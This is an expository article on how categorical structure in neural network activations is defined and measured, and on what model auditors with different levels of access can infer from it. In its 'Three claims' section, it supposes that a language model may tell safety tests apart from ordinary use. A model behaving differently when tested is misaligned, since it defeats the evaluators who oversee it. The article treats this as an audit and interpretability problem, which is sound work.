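# Categorical structure in neural networks and whether auditors can detect it

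## What is categorical structure, and what would an auditor want from it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through many simple connected units. These units produce intermediate numbers that no programmer chose. Categorical structure is a pattern in those numbers in which inputs from one category lie closer to one another than to inputs from other categories, or fall on their own side of a boundary. A category is any set of inputs that a rule or label groups together, whether or not the network represents the grouping. Psychologists are interested in the pattern because human perception shows something like it. Auditors, the people or automated systems that examine a trained model, are interested because it may show properties that the model's outputs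 don't. For example, a model can answer two kinds of question in the same even tone but process them quite differently.

### Layers, activations and distance

A neural network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the numbers their units produce for a given input are called hidden activations.

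Three units give three numbers per input, and three numbers fix a point in a room. Suppose one photograph of a cat produces the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a second cat (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) and a truck (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The ordinary straight-line distance between two points *a* and *b* is the square root of the summed squared differences:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)²]

The two cats are then about 0.22 apart, and the first cat and the truck about 1.15. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so the space has that many dimensions, but the distance formula is the same, with more terms. Two photographs may be close together in one layer and far apart in another. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) examines a familiar account of how layers differ, in which the early layers of an image classifier respond to colours and textures,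 the middle layers to parts such as eyes, ears and fur, and the last to whole animals.

The weights are set by training. They start out random, and so do the network's answers. The training procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would shrink the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the better direction. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. For an image classifier, the right answer is a category label that somebody attached to the picture. For a language model in its main phase of training, it is the word or word fragment that came next in the text, so no such labels are needed. Nobody specifies what the hidden activations should look like in either case. If the activations for different cats end up close together, that is a by-product of reducing errors at the output.

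### Categorical perception in people

The idea that categories might reshape an inner space comes from research on speech. Listeners hear many acoustically different sounds as the same consonant. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues asked whether people can tell two sounds apart more easily when they hear them as different consonants than when they hear them as the same one, even if the acoustic differences are similar in size.

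They synthesised a series of syllables running from /be/ through /de/ to /ge/, changing the second formant transition, a brief glide in one of the voice's resonances at the start of the syllable, in equal physical steps. According to Goldstone and Hendrickson's *Categorical perception* (2009), listeners switched rather abruptly from naming the syllables /be/ to naming them /de/ around the fourth step, and from /de/ to /ge/ around the ninth or tenth. In a second task, they heard sounds A, B and X and said whether X matched A or B. Accuracy rose when A and B were further apart in the series, but whether they were one, two or three steps apart, it peaked near the places where the naming switched. This is categorical perception, in which equal physical differences seem larger across a category boundary than within a category.

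The boldest reading of such results holds that listeners retain nothing except the category. On that reading their naming should predict their discrimination exactly. With two categories, if a listener assigns one sound to category A with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, the chance of a correct answer in the matching task is

P(correct) = [1 + (p₁ − p₂)²] / 2

If a listener calls one sound A 95 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, the formula predicts 50.1 per cent correct, which is about the same as guessing. For a pair at 90 and 10 per cent, it predicts 82 per cent. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that real listeners rarely fit the formula. They do better than it predicts, so they must retain some detail beyond the category, although the fit improves when they have to remember the sounds for longer.

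Some researchers would go further and drop the notion for speech altogether. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, calls the effect an artifact of task demands and argues that fifty years of work point to a largely continuous encoding of sound. *Moving away from deficiency models*, an article on bilingual listeners, describes one such experiment, which used a series of words between "beach" and "peach". Participants clicked on a picture while a camera tracked their eyes. Their clicks were categorical, but their eye movements were graded: even when they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach as the sound moved towards "peach".

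This dispute is a warning for anyone studying networks, because sharply divided answers are compatible with a smooth gradient inside. It does not settle what networks do. A psychologist has to infer a listener's inner encoding from button presses and eye movements, whereas someone with access to a network can measure its activations directly.

Four-month-old infants already show heightened sensitivity in the same regions of the speech series as adults, which suggests that hearing itself contributes to those boundaries. But learning also matters, at least for some categories. Goldstone trained adults to categorize sixteen squares that varied in size and brightness, with the category boundary in the middle of one of the two dimensions. Afterwards they judged differences along that dimension more accurately, and they improved most at the new boundary. The effect was mostly a stretching between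 categories. Livingston and colleagues used line drawings that resembled biological cells and found mostly that members of the same category became harder to tell apart. The corresponding changes in a network are between-category separation, in which training increases the distances between activations of members of different categories, and within-category compression, in which it reduces the distances among activations of members of the same category. The human results give no reason to expect that the two always occur together.

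### Compression, clusters, boundaries and directions

Writers on neural networks often treat several geometric claims as one. Räz's survey, for example, describes concepts as clusters of activation patterns with a meaning, and also covers a method that represents a concept as a direction. Clusters and directions are both reasonable to look for, but a network can have one without the other.

Within-category compression means that members of a category have moved closer together over training, whether or not they have also moved away from neighbouring categories. For categories to form discrete clusters, there must be sparse or empty space between them, so that someone who had never seen the labels could still guess where one group ended and the next began. A flat boundary requires only that some straight cut can separate one category from the other. The cut is a line in two dimensions, a plane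 in three, and a "hyperplane", which behaves in the same way, in higher dimensions. A direction represents a property if inputs have more of the property the further their points lie along it.

A flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly even when they don't form clusters. If we spread sand evenly over a square tray one metre wide, then dye the grains left of the middle line red and those right of it blue, a flat boundary divides the colours without error. But the sand has no clusters, because it is as dense along the middle line as anywhere else, and without the dye nobody could tell where the line had been. A red grain one centimetre from the line has blue grains two centimetres away, while the red grains at the far edge are almost half a metre away.

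Average distances in the tray can also mislead. Two red grains are about 40 centimetres apart on average, and a red grain and a blue one about 64. An investigator who compared only these averages would find that the categories "hold together", even though somebody has merely drawn a line across an even spread. This is why the definition of compression requires a comparison with the state before training, and why measures of clustering need to be used carefully.

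Other arrangements of the sand show how the remaining cases differ. If we squeeze the tray from top to bottom to half its height, grains of the same colour move closer together, but no gap opens at the line between the colours. If we heap the red sand in the centre and lay the blue sand in a ring around it, with bare tray between, there are two obvious groups that no straight cut can divide. If the colour instead fades gradually from red on the left to blue on the right, the left-to-right direction represents how blue the sand is, but there is no natural place for a boundary.

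Boundaries and directions are the easiest pair to confuse because every flat boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. One well-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), uses this direction to represent a concept. As Räz describes it, a user collects examples of the concept and random counterexamples, finds the hyperplane that best separates their activations in some layer, and takes the perpendicular direction as the network's version of the concept. The method then checks how well that direction lines up with the direction of a class the network predicts. Since every such boundary has a perpendicular direction, finding it adds no evidence beyond the boundary itself. Whether movement along the direction tracks the property and whether the network's output depends on it are separate questions.

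An auditor might find clusters with gaps between them by searching without labels. To find a boundary across an even spread, the auditor must already suspect the category and have examples of it. If compression has gone far enough, the differences among members of a category may no longer be there.

### Who audits, and what they can see

Both a developer's own staff and outsiders examine its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists outside evaluators of the most capable models. They include a handful of private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. How much these evaluators can learn about categorical structure depends heavily on their access.

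With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This allows behavioural tests similar to those on Liberman's listeners, and it is just as hard to infer internal structure from the answers. White-box access covers the weights and all activations, so the auditor can measure distances between activations directly. Grey-box access lies in between, but its definition varies. Brundage and colleagues include "some activation patterns", and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise allow for limited access to hidden activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of a deployed system with no view of the model's internals, which would not let an auditor measure distances between activations.

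Brundage and colleagues classify training data as "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation and source code. A person may have either the data or the activations without the other. The data matter here because they show which properties occurred together during training.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators received only black-box access, and that evaluators rarely if ever saw model internals or training data. Time is also short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because access is so limited, most people who can study the activations of a leading commercial model work for the company that made it. Outsiders with suitable hardware can still study the internals of a model whose developer has published the weights. A developer can also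 offer what Charnock and colleagues call structured access, an interface through which outsiders run certain analyses of the internals without holding the weights.

### Three claims to establish

Suppose an auditor has access to a language model's activations and wants to know whether the model distinguishes safety tests from ordinary use. She runs a thousand prompts of each kind, records the activations in one layer, and finds that the two sets occupy different regions of activation space. To conclude that the model has a concept of being tested, she still needs to support three claims, each with its own evidence.

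The structure must exist. The auditor has to say which of the four kinds of structure she means, how she measures it, and what she compares it with. She has to specify these because, as the sand tray shows, average distances can differ where there are no clusters, and a cut can divide the two sets even if there is no gap between them.

The structure must also follow the category itself, not something correlated with it. Test prompts may be longer than ordinary ones, more formal, or full of invented names, and any of these differences could produce the same two groups. Räz discusses an image-recognition network that had learned to recognise airfields and hangars. Researchers found a unit in it that responded to regions showing aeroplanes, and they credited the network with the concept "airplane". Räz points out that the network may register a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person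 sees a plane. Careful labelling would not remove this problem, because many different properties can pick out the same set of examples. Räz thinks that synthetic data and a combination of methods can help to some extent. Our auditor could write ordinary prompts that match the tests in length and tone, and see which group they fall into. If she knew the training data, she would also know which other correlated properties to check.

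Finally, the network must use the structure. Activations can carry information that no later layer uses, so the two groups can be real and follow the right category without affecting what the model does. In the strict sense that matters to an audit, a category is a concept only if the network both represents it and uses it to compute its output. The direct way to test for use is to change the activations and observe whether the output changes. For this, the auditor must be able to alter activations while the model runs, because recorded activations are not enough, however many she has.

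## How is the structure measured?

Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of how far apart two sets of activations lie. Some compare average distances, whole distributions of distances, or variances. Others track how activations change across a series of blended inputs, compare measured distances with a predicted table, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from hidden activations. The same network can look strongly categorical by one measure and barely categorical by another.

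To illustrate the differences, suppose a hidden layer has only one unit, so every activation is a point on a line. Before training, the two members of category A lie at 0 and 2, and the two members of category B lie at 3 and 5. After training, A's members lie at 0 and 0.5, and B's lie at 5 and 5.5.

### Average distances and their overlap

Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, compare average distances before and after a small network learns two categories. Let D_A be the mean distance between members of A, D_B the same for B, and D_AB the mean distance between a member of A and a member of B. With *u* for the state before the network has seen any labels and *s* for the state after it has learned them, the two measures are

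SP_w = [(D_Aˢ + D_Bˢ) − (D_Aᵘ + D_Bᵘ)] / 2

SP_b = D_ABˢ − D_ABᵘ

A negative SP_w means within-category compression, and a positive SP_b means between-category separation. (The printed formula for D_ABᵘ repeats the symbol for the activations after learning, evidently a misprint, since SP_b would then always be zero.) In the example, the distance within each category falls from 2 to 0.5, so SP_w is −1.5. The four distances between the categories are 1, 3, 3 and 5 before training and 4.5, 5, 5 and 5.5 afterwards. Their mean rises from 3 to 5, so SP_b is +2.

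Averages hide overlap. Before training, the points at 2 and 3 are only 1 apart although they belong to different categories, which makes them closer than either pair from the same category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning*, therefore compare the full distributions. For every possible cut-off *t*, their categoricality index takes the share of within-category distances no larger than *t* and the share of between-category distances no larger than *t*, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

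index = max over t of |F_within(t) − F_between(t)|

Statisticians know this as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Before training, a cut-off of 2 takes in both within-category distances but only one of the four between-category distances, so the index is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. After training, every within-category distance is smaller than every between-category distance, and the index is 1. (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use cosine distance, which depends only on a point's direction from zero. That is of no use on a line, so the example uses ordinary distance.)

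The index can't rise above 1, however far apart the categories are. If A lay at 0 and 0.9 and B at 2 and 2.9, the closest pair from different categories would be 1.1 apart and the index would already be 1.

### Variances and silhouettes

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measure spread instead of pairwise distance. For an activation *h* of class *c*, let μ_c be the class mean, the average activation of that class, and μ_G the average of all activations. Two matrices record the spread in every direction:

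Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples

Σ_B = average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the C classes

The collapse ratio is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where C is the number of classes. It roughly divides the spread of examples around their class means (Σ_W) by the spread of the class means (Σ_B). The trace, Tr, adds up the result over directions. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which divides only along directions in which the class means differ. Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse, because C class means differ in at most C − 1 directions and a layer has many more.

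With one unit, each matrix is a single variance. Before training, each point lies 1 from its class mean and each class mean lies 1.5 from the overall mean, so the ratio is (1²/1.5²)/2 = 0.22. After training, the distances are 0.25 and 2.5, and the ratio is 0.005.

The pseudoinverse ignores spread in directions where the class means don't differ. If the members of two categories lie along parallel line segments, side by side, the class means differ only across the gap, so the ratio is zero however long the segments are. A ratio near zero therefore doesn't prove that the differences among members have disappeared. Papyan and colleagues' definition of collapse is stricter because it requires Σ_W itself to shrink to zero.

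The silhouette score is calculated point by point. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give it as

S(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max{a(i), b(i)}

where a(i) is the mean distance from point *i* to the other members of its category and b(i) is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other category. The score runs from −1 to 1. Before training, the point at 0 is 2 from its partner and on average 4 from B, so it scores 0.5. The point at 2 is 2 from its partner and on average 2 from B, so it scores 0. B mirrors A, and the mean is 0.25. After training it is about 0.90.

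Both measures suit compact, rounded groups. When a blue ring of sand surrounds the red heap, the blue grains are on average about 1.27 ring-radii from each other but only 1 from the heap. Their silhouette score is therefore about −0.21, even though bare tray separates the ring from the heap. The collapse ratio does even worse. The average position of the ring is its centre, where the heap sits, so the two class means nearly coincide and the ratio becomes enormous.

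### What happens when the scale changes

Now double all the final coordinates, so that A lies at 0 and 1 and B at 10 and 11.

| Measure | Before training | After training | After training, coordinates doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP_w | – | −1.5 | −1 |
| SP_b | – | +2 | +7 |
| Categoricality index | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Collapse ratio | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Mean silhouette | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

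Only SP_w and SP_b change. If the coordinates were multiplied by four, the distance within each category would return to 2 and SP_w would be zero, so the compression would seem to have disappeared. Yet the next layer could keep the network's output the same by dividing its weights by four. Conversely, Thériault and colleagues attribute the stronger compression and weaker separation in some of their simulations partly to the whole activation space shrinking. An investigator who reports SP_w should therefore also report the average distance over all pairs, or divide by it.

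Measures that don't depend on scale can still give conflicting results. For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each category is a cloud of random points with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres of the clouds are 10 apart. Two members of one category are typically 44.7 apart, and two members of different categories 45.8. The mean silhouette is only about 0.02, which looks like no structure, while the collapse ratio, also 0.02, looks like strong collapse. A flat boundary halfway between the centres misplaces fewer than one point in a million. A low silhouette therefore doesn't rule out a clean boundary in a wide layer, because small random differences in a thousand directions can add up to a distance much larger than the one between the centres.

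### Morphed series and predicted distances

The method closest to Liberman's speech experiment follows a series of inputs across a category boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal built such a series between handwritten digits, for example from a 4 to a 9. To avoid superimposing the two images, as mixing their pixels would, they used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. They moved in small steps from one digit's code to the other's, and at each step measured the distance between neighbouring images in a hidden layer of the classifier. If the distances peak where the classifier's answer changes, the space has stretched at the boundary, as it does in categorical perception.

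The method measures stretching only along the chosen path. It can't show that the categories form separate clusters, because the morphs fill the gap between them. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal began with 4,500 pairs of digits and kept 1,650. They discarded series that entered a third category or had their boundary too near one end, so their result is about pairs that blend smoothly.

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activations with the distances a hypothesis predicts. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) used this method to test whether language models separate one-digit from two-digit numbers. Each number from 4 to 20 was placed in several sentences and its activations were averaged over them, giving 136 distances between the 17 numbers. One hypothesis says that the distance between two numbers is the difference of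 their logarithms, so 9 and 10 should be slightly closer (0.105) than 8 and 9 (0.118). The rival hypothesis adds 1 to the distance between any two numbers on opposite sides of the boundary, so 9 and 10 should be 1.105 apart.

Cacioli scored each hypothesis by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree in order, regardless of the sizes of the numbers. Adding 1 already ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that doesn't, so adding 5 would fit equally well. A good fit therefore shows that pairs across the boundary tend to be further apart, but not how much further.

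Because both tables contain the logarithmic distances, both can fit well. In one eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the highest correlations at any layer were 0.940 with the boundary and 0.921 without it. Cacioli therefore also tested boundaries where none should exist. In the same model, a false boundary at 150 improved the correlation by an average of 0.017, and the real one at 100 improved it by 0.319. It is better to compare the improvement at a real boundary with the improvement at a false one than with zero.

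### Probes and control tasks

The most common probe is linear, meaning it looks for flat boundaries between the labelled groups. A high score shows that the probe can recover the property from the activations. It doesn't show that the activations form clusters, because a flat boundary can also divide evenly spread points.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might always have tag 12. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can assign them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The test would have been weaker if each occurrence had its own random tag,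 because a probe could not have applied what it learned from one occurrence to another.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech but also 92.8 on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

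Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there.

A probe's selectivity, the difference between its scores on the real task and on a random control task, depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a high control score. Activations that make word identity easy to read also help with the control task. In the paper, a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would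 have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcuts they think a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from successive positions in a language model's written reasoning. The probes predict whether patching in an activation will succeed. Because patches from earlier positions succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position cannot help a probe tell them apart. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control. An auditor who suspects that a probe relies on prompt length could likewise shuffle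 the labels among prompts of equal length.

### What to compare the number with

An index of 0.75 or a probe accuracy of 90 per cent means little without a baseline. One baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Even with random weights, similar inputs tend to produce similar activations, so categories that already differ in their pixels or words can look separate before the network has learned anything. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe on an untrained network reached 96.3 per cent accuracy.

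*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics identified brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT, from which a probe recovered some information about whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. It argues that the troublesome effects are those that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. It also suggests more specific baselines, such as partly trained versions of the network or a network with only one block of weights randomised again.

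In Thériault and colleagues' measures, SP_w and SP_b, the "before" state is an autoencoder already trained to reproduce the inputs. The measures therefore capture the effect of labels beyond that of familiarity with the inputs. If the baseline were a network with random weights, the same formulas would mix the two effects.

Shuffled labels show how large a score can be by luck. The investigator shuffles the labels, recomputes the score and repeats this K times. If *m* of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one,

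p = (1 + m) / (K + 1)

estimates how often luck would do as well. The four points on the line could never pass such a test. There are only three ways to divide them into two pairs, so even the best division would turn up by luck a third of the time.

Each shuffle should also repeat any search the investigator made. Suppose she tests 32 layers, reports the best, and uses a threshold that a layer would pass by chance 5 per cent of the time. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass by chance about 81 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found this inflation in comparisons between two networks. They correct for it by also taking the best score over all layers in every shuffle, and comparing the real best score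 with these shuffled best scores. They also found that wide layers can raise similarity scores even when two sets of activations are unrelated.

Shuffling the labels cannot rule out a correlated property as the cause of a difference. If test prompts are longer than ordinary ones, shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as their link with testing, so a difference caused only by length passes easily. Investigators therefore also measure distances between the inputs themselves. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal morphed dogs into cats, a tongue appearing in the picture caused a peak in the early layers that was unrelated to the category boundary. The distances between the raw images had the same peak. They also morphed one dog into another and one cat into another, where no category boundary should appear.

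Finally, the investigator needs held-out data, examples that played no part in training. Papyan and colleagues computed the collapse ratio on training images, so a low value doesn't show that new images would gather as tightly. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal computed their index on test images. A probe needs its own held-out data, particularly in a wide layer. With 2,000 prompts and 4,096 units, a flat boundary can almost always separate the prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new prompts counts as evidence.

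### A few very large dimensions

Cosine similarity is popular for comparing activations because it disregards their overall size:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of *u*. Cosine distance is 1 minus this. Every unit contributes a term to the sum, so a few very large terms can decide the result. Suppose two activations both have the value 30 in one unit, while their remaining parts each have length 10 and are at right angles. The cosine is 900/1,000 = 0.9, even though the activations have only one unit in common.

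Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found units with unusually large activations in four transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one layer of XLNet, a single unit out of 768 accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity of 0.98 between random words. These units also determined which pairs looked similar. After one unit was removed from a late layer of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. The large units tracked word position and punctuation, and were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. An auditor could therefore find two "clusters" that only reflect where in the prompt she took the activations.

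The problem persists in recent work. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations over all the words of an input and found similarities close to 1.000 for practically any two concepts, even random pairs. Enormous activations at the first position caused this, so the study had to leave that position out. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes unusually large activations in image networks that occur in the same units for different images, which also raises the cosine similarity between those images.

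Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each unit's average, and often also divide by its standard deviation. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that subtracting the average reduced the mean similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in an image model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that doing both brought similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

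Correcting for the bias causes other problems. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that, once the bias is removed, similarities in high-dimensional spaces cluster around zero and become hard to tell apart. With only two categories, subtracting the overall mean also leaves the class means pointing in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 regardless of how far apart they are. Cacioli obtained the same pattern with cosine and ordinary distance, which is reassuring but not sufficient, because Timkey and van Schijndel found that the large units dominate ordinary distance too. Repeating the analysis on standardised activations is a better test.

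### Gaps that plots and algorithms create

Papers often show clusters as separate coloured groups of points on a two-dimensional plot. The usual tool is t-SNE, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and is designed to keep neighbours together. For each point, it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities of being neighbours, which add up to one. It then arranges the points on the plot so that their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

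Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE plot, because t-SNE turns the distances into probabilities that add up to one, and the extra factor cancels. Suppose members of a category are 1 apart and members of different categories are 10 apart, which gives a silhouette of 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance makes the distances 100.005 and 100.499, and the silhouette falls to 0.005, but the t-SNE plot stays the same. Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that a plot with perfect clusters can come from data with arbitrarily weak ones. They also show that when all points are almost equally far apart, as often happens in wide layers, changing the squared distances by about one per cent can produce completely different plots.

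In these examples the order of the distances is real, and only its strength is misleading. But t-SNE can also hide real clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of well-clustered data that t-SNE doesn't display as clusters, even with different settings. Bergam and colleagues hid two clear clusters in a t-SNE plot by adding one point at the mean of the data. Their proofs cover only t-SNE, but they cite evidence from genetics that UMAP, a related method, also distorts distances and neighbourhoods. Investigators can use a plot to decide where to look, but they should measure the gap in the original activations.

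Clustering algorithms carry a similar risk. In k-means, the investigator chooses a number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It always returns *k* groups, even from pure noise. If points lie evenly along a line and *k* is 2, it cuts the line in the middle. The halves then have a mean silhouette of about 0.63, a categoricality index of 0.67 and a collapse ratio of 0.17, despite having no gap between them. The silhouette and the collapse ratio both look better than those of the example categories before training. A fair comparison is to run the same algorithm on artificial data with a similar overall spread and no gaps.

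Some researchers also treat stability as evidence, arguing that real groups should reappear when the algorithm starts again from a different random state. *Ablating Archetypes* shows how the large average activation can inflate stability too, since any two centres near that average look alike. Even a readable description of a group is weak evidence that training produced the group. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Automated scores of how interpretable those directions were did not separate trained transformers from random ones.

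## Does training on categories compress distances within them?

In small networks, it does. Researchers who recorded hidden activations before and after category training found that members of a category tended to move closer together and that different categories moved apart. In deeper image classifiers, most measurements compare distances within categories to distances between them. The contrast grows, but it isn't always clear whether this is because members moved closer together or because categories moved apart. The size of the effect varies widely, depending on how different the categories were before training, the layer, and details of the training.

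### Eight lines and two names

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, first trained small networks to reproduce eight "lines" of different lengths. Each network had eight input units, one hidden layer of 2 to 12 units, and eight output units. The researchers measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of lines. They then added a ninth output unit and trained the network to classify lines 1 to 4 as "short" and lines 5 to 8 as "long" while still reproducing them, and measured the distances again. As in Thériault and colleagues' later work, the baseline was a network already trained on the inputs, although further training alone might also shift the hidden activations somewhat.

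Harnad and colleagues coded the lines in six ways, using three versions each of a place code and a thermometer code. In the discrete place code, each length has its own unit, so line 4 is 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. Any two lines differ in exactly two units, so the input makes line 4 no more like line 5 than like line 8. In the discrete thermometer code, line 4 is 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, and it differs from line 5 in one unit and from line 8 in four. Each code also had a coarse version, in which activity spills over into neighbouring units, and a version with lateral inhibition, in which an active unit suppresses its neighbours. For each of the six codings, the researchers trained 50 networks to reproduce the lines, then used each network as the starting point for ten more that also learned the names.

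The effect appeared in all six codings, even in the discrete place code, where all the lines were equally far apart before the naming. Harnad and colleagues didn't rank the codings by the size of the effect, because the distances were on different scales.

The effect persisted as the hidden layer grew, which counted against their initial suspicion that the layer was too small. A network that has to squeeze eight inputs into four units might push similar lines together simply to save space, but then the effect should fade as units are added. Most networks with two hidden units failed to learn the names, but the effect was present with three units and still present with twelve, more than the number of inputs. The larger networks did spread all the lines further apart, whichever category they belonged to. This general spread works against compression in absolute terms, even if the contrast between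 the categories remains.

The effect could also have come from overtraining, with the network pushing the categories apart long after it could sort them. To test this, Harnad and colleagues stopped some networks as soon as they could separate the short lines from the long ones. The effect was already present in these networks but smaller, so further training enlarges it beyond what the task seems to need.

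In a third test, Harnad and colleagues compared the average of many networks that had only reproduced the lines with the average of many other networks that had also named them, rather than following the same network through both stages. The effect was much weaker and disappeared in some codings. Some weakening is expected, because networks with different random starting weights arrange the same lines differently, and this variation can hide a modest change. But an auditor who has no copy of the model from before it learned the category has to make a comparison more like this one.

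They also left some lines, such as 3 and 6, out of the naming stage to see whether these would still move with their categories. The omitted lines did so only with coarse coding. In discrete place coding, the one input unit that is active for line 3 is inactive for all the others, so training on the others doesn't change the weights leading from it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because thermometer-coded lines share units even without spillover, and the untrained lines didn't move with their categories in the discrete version of that coding either.

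### When the category already stands out

Thériault and colleagues varied the category itself to test how the effect depends on it, which the eight lines don't show. Their inputs were lists of *N* features, each either −1 or 1. In each simulation, *k* of the features followed the category: all members of A had the same values on them, and all members of B had the opposite values. The other *N* − *k* features were random. The network first learned to reproduce 1,500 such lists without labels, then learned to sort them into A and B until it was right 99 per cent of the time. They used lists of 10, 20, 50 and 100 features and repeated each simulation five times with new random values.

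As *k* fell, both compression and separation generally grew. In other words, labels changed the hidden layer most when few features distinguished the categories.

The distances between inputs before training help explain why. Two lists with opposite values on a feature differ by 2 there, which adds 4 to their squared distance. Two members of the same category differ on about half of the random features, so their squared distance averages 2(N − k). Two members of different categories also differ on all *k* category features, which raises the average to 2(N + k). With 20 features, the typical distances (the square roots of these averages) are as follows.

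| Features that follow the category (k) | Distance within a category | Distance between categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 1.05 |

When *k* is 18, the categories are already more than four times as far apart as members of the same category. A network that learns without labels will also preserve this difference, because learning to reproduce the inputs favors the directions in which they vary most. The category features all change together, so the variance along their shared direction is *k* times that of a single random feature. At *k* = 18, no network could reproduce the lists well without representing that direction. Adding labels afterwards therefore changes these relative distances little.

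At *k* = 2, the shared direction has only twice the variance of a random feature, so learning without labels is much less likely to favour it. Labels then make a large difference, because the network gives more weight to the two features that distinguish the categories, which moves the categories apart, and less to the other eighteen, which account for all the distance within a category.

Thériault and colleagues compare the easy case to a person who has seen hundreds of pictures of cats and cars without hearing what they are called. Cats and cars already look so different that the person only needs to learn which name goes with which. So an auditor who finds little change after category training shouldn't conclude that the network doesn't use the category, because the network may have separated the categories before it was trained on the labels.

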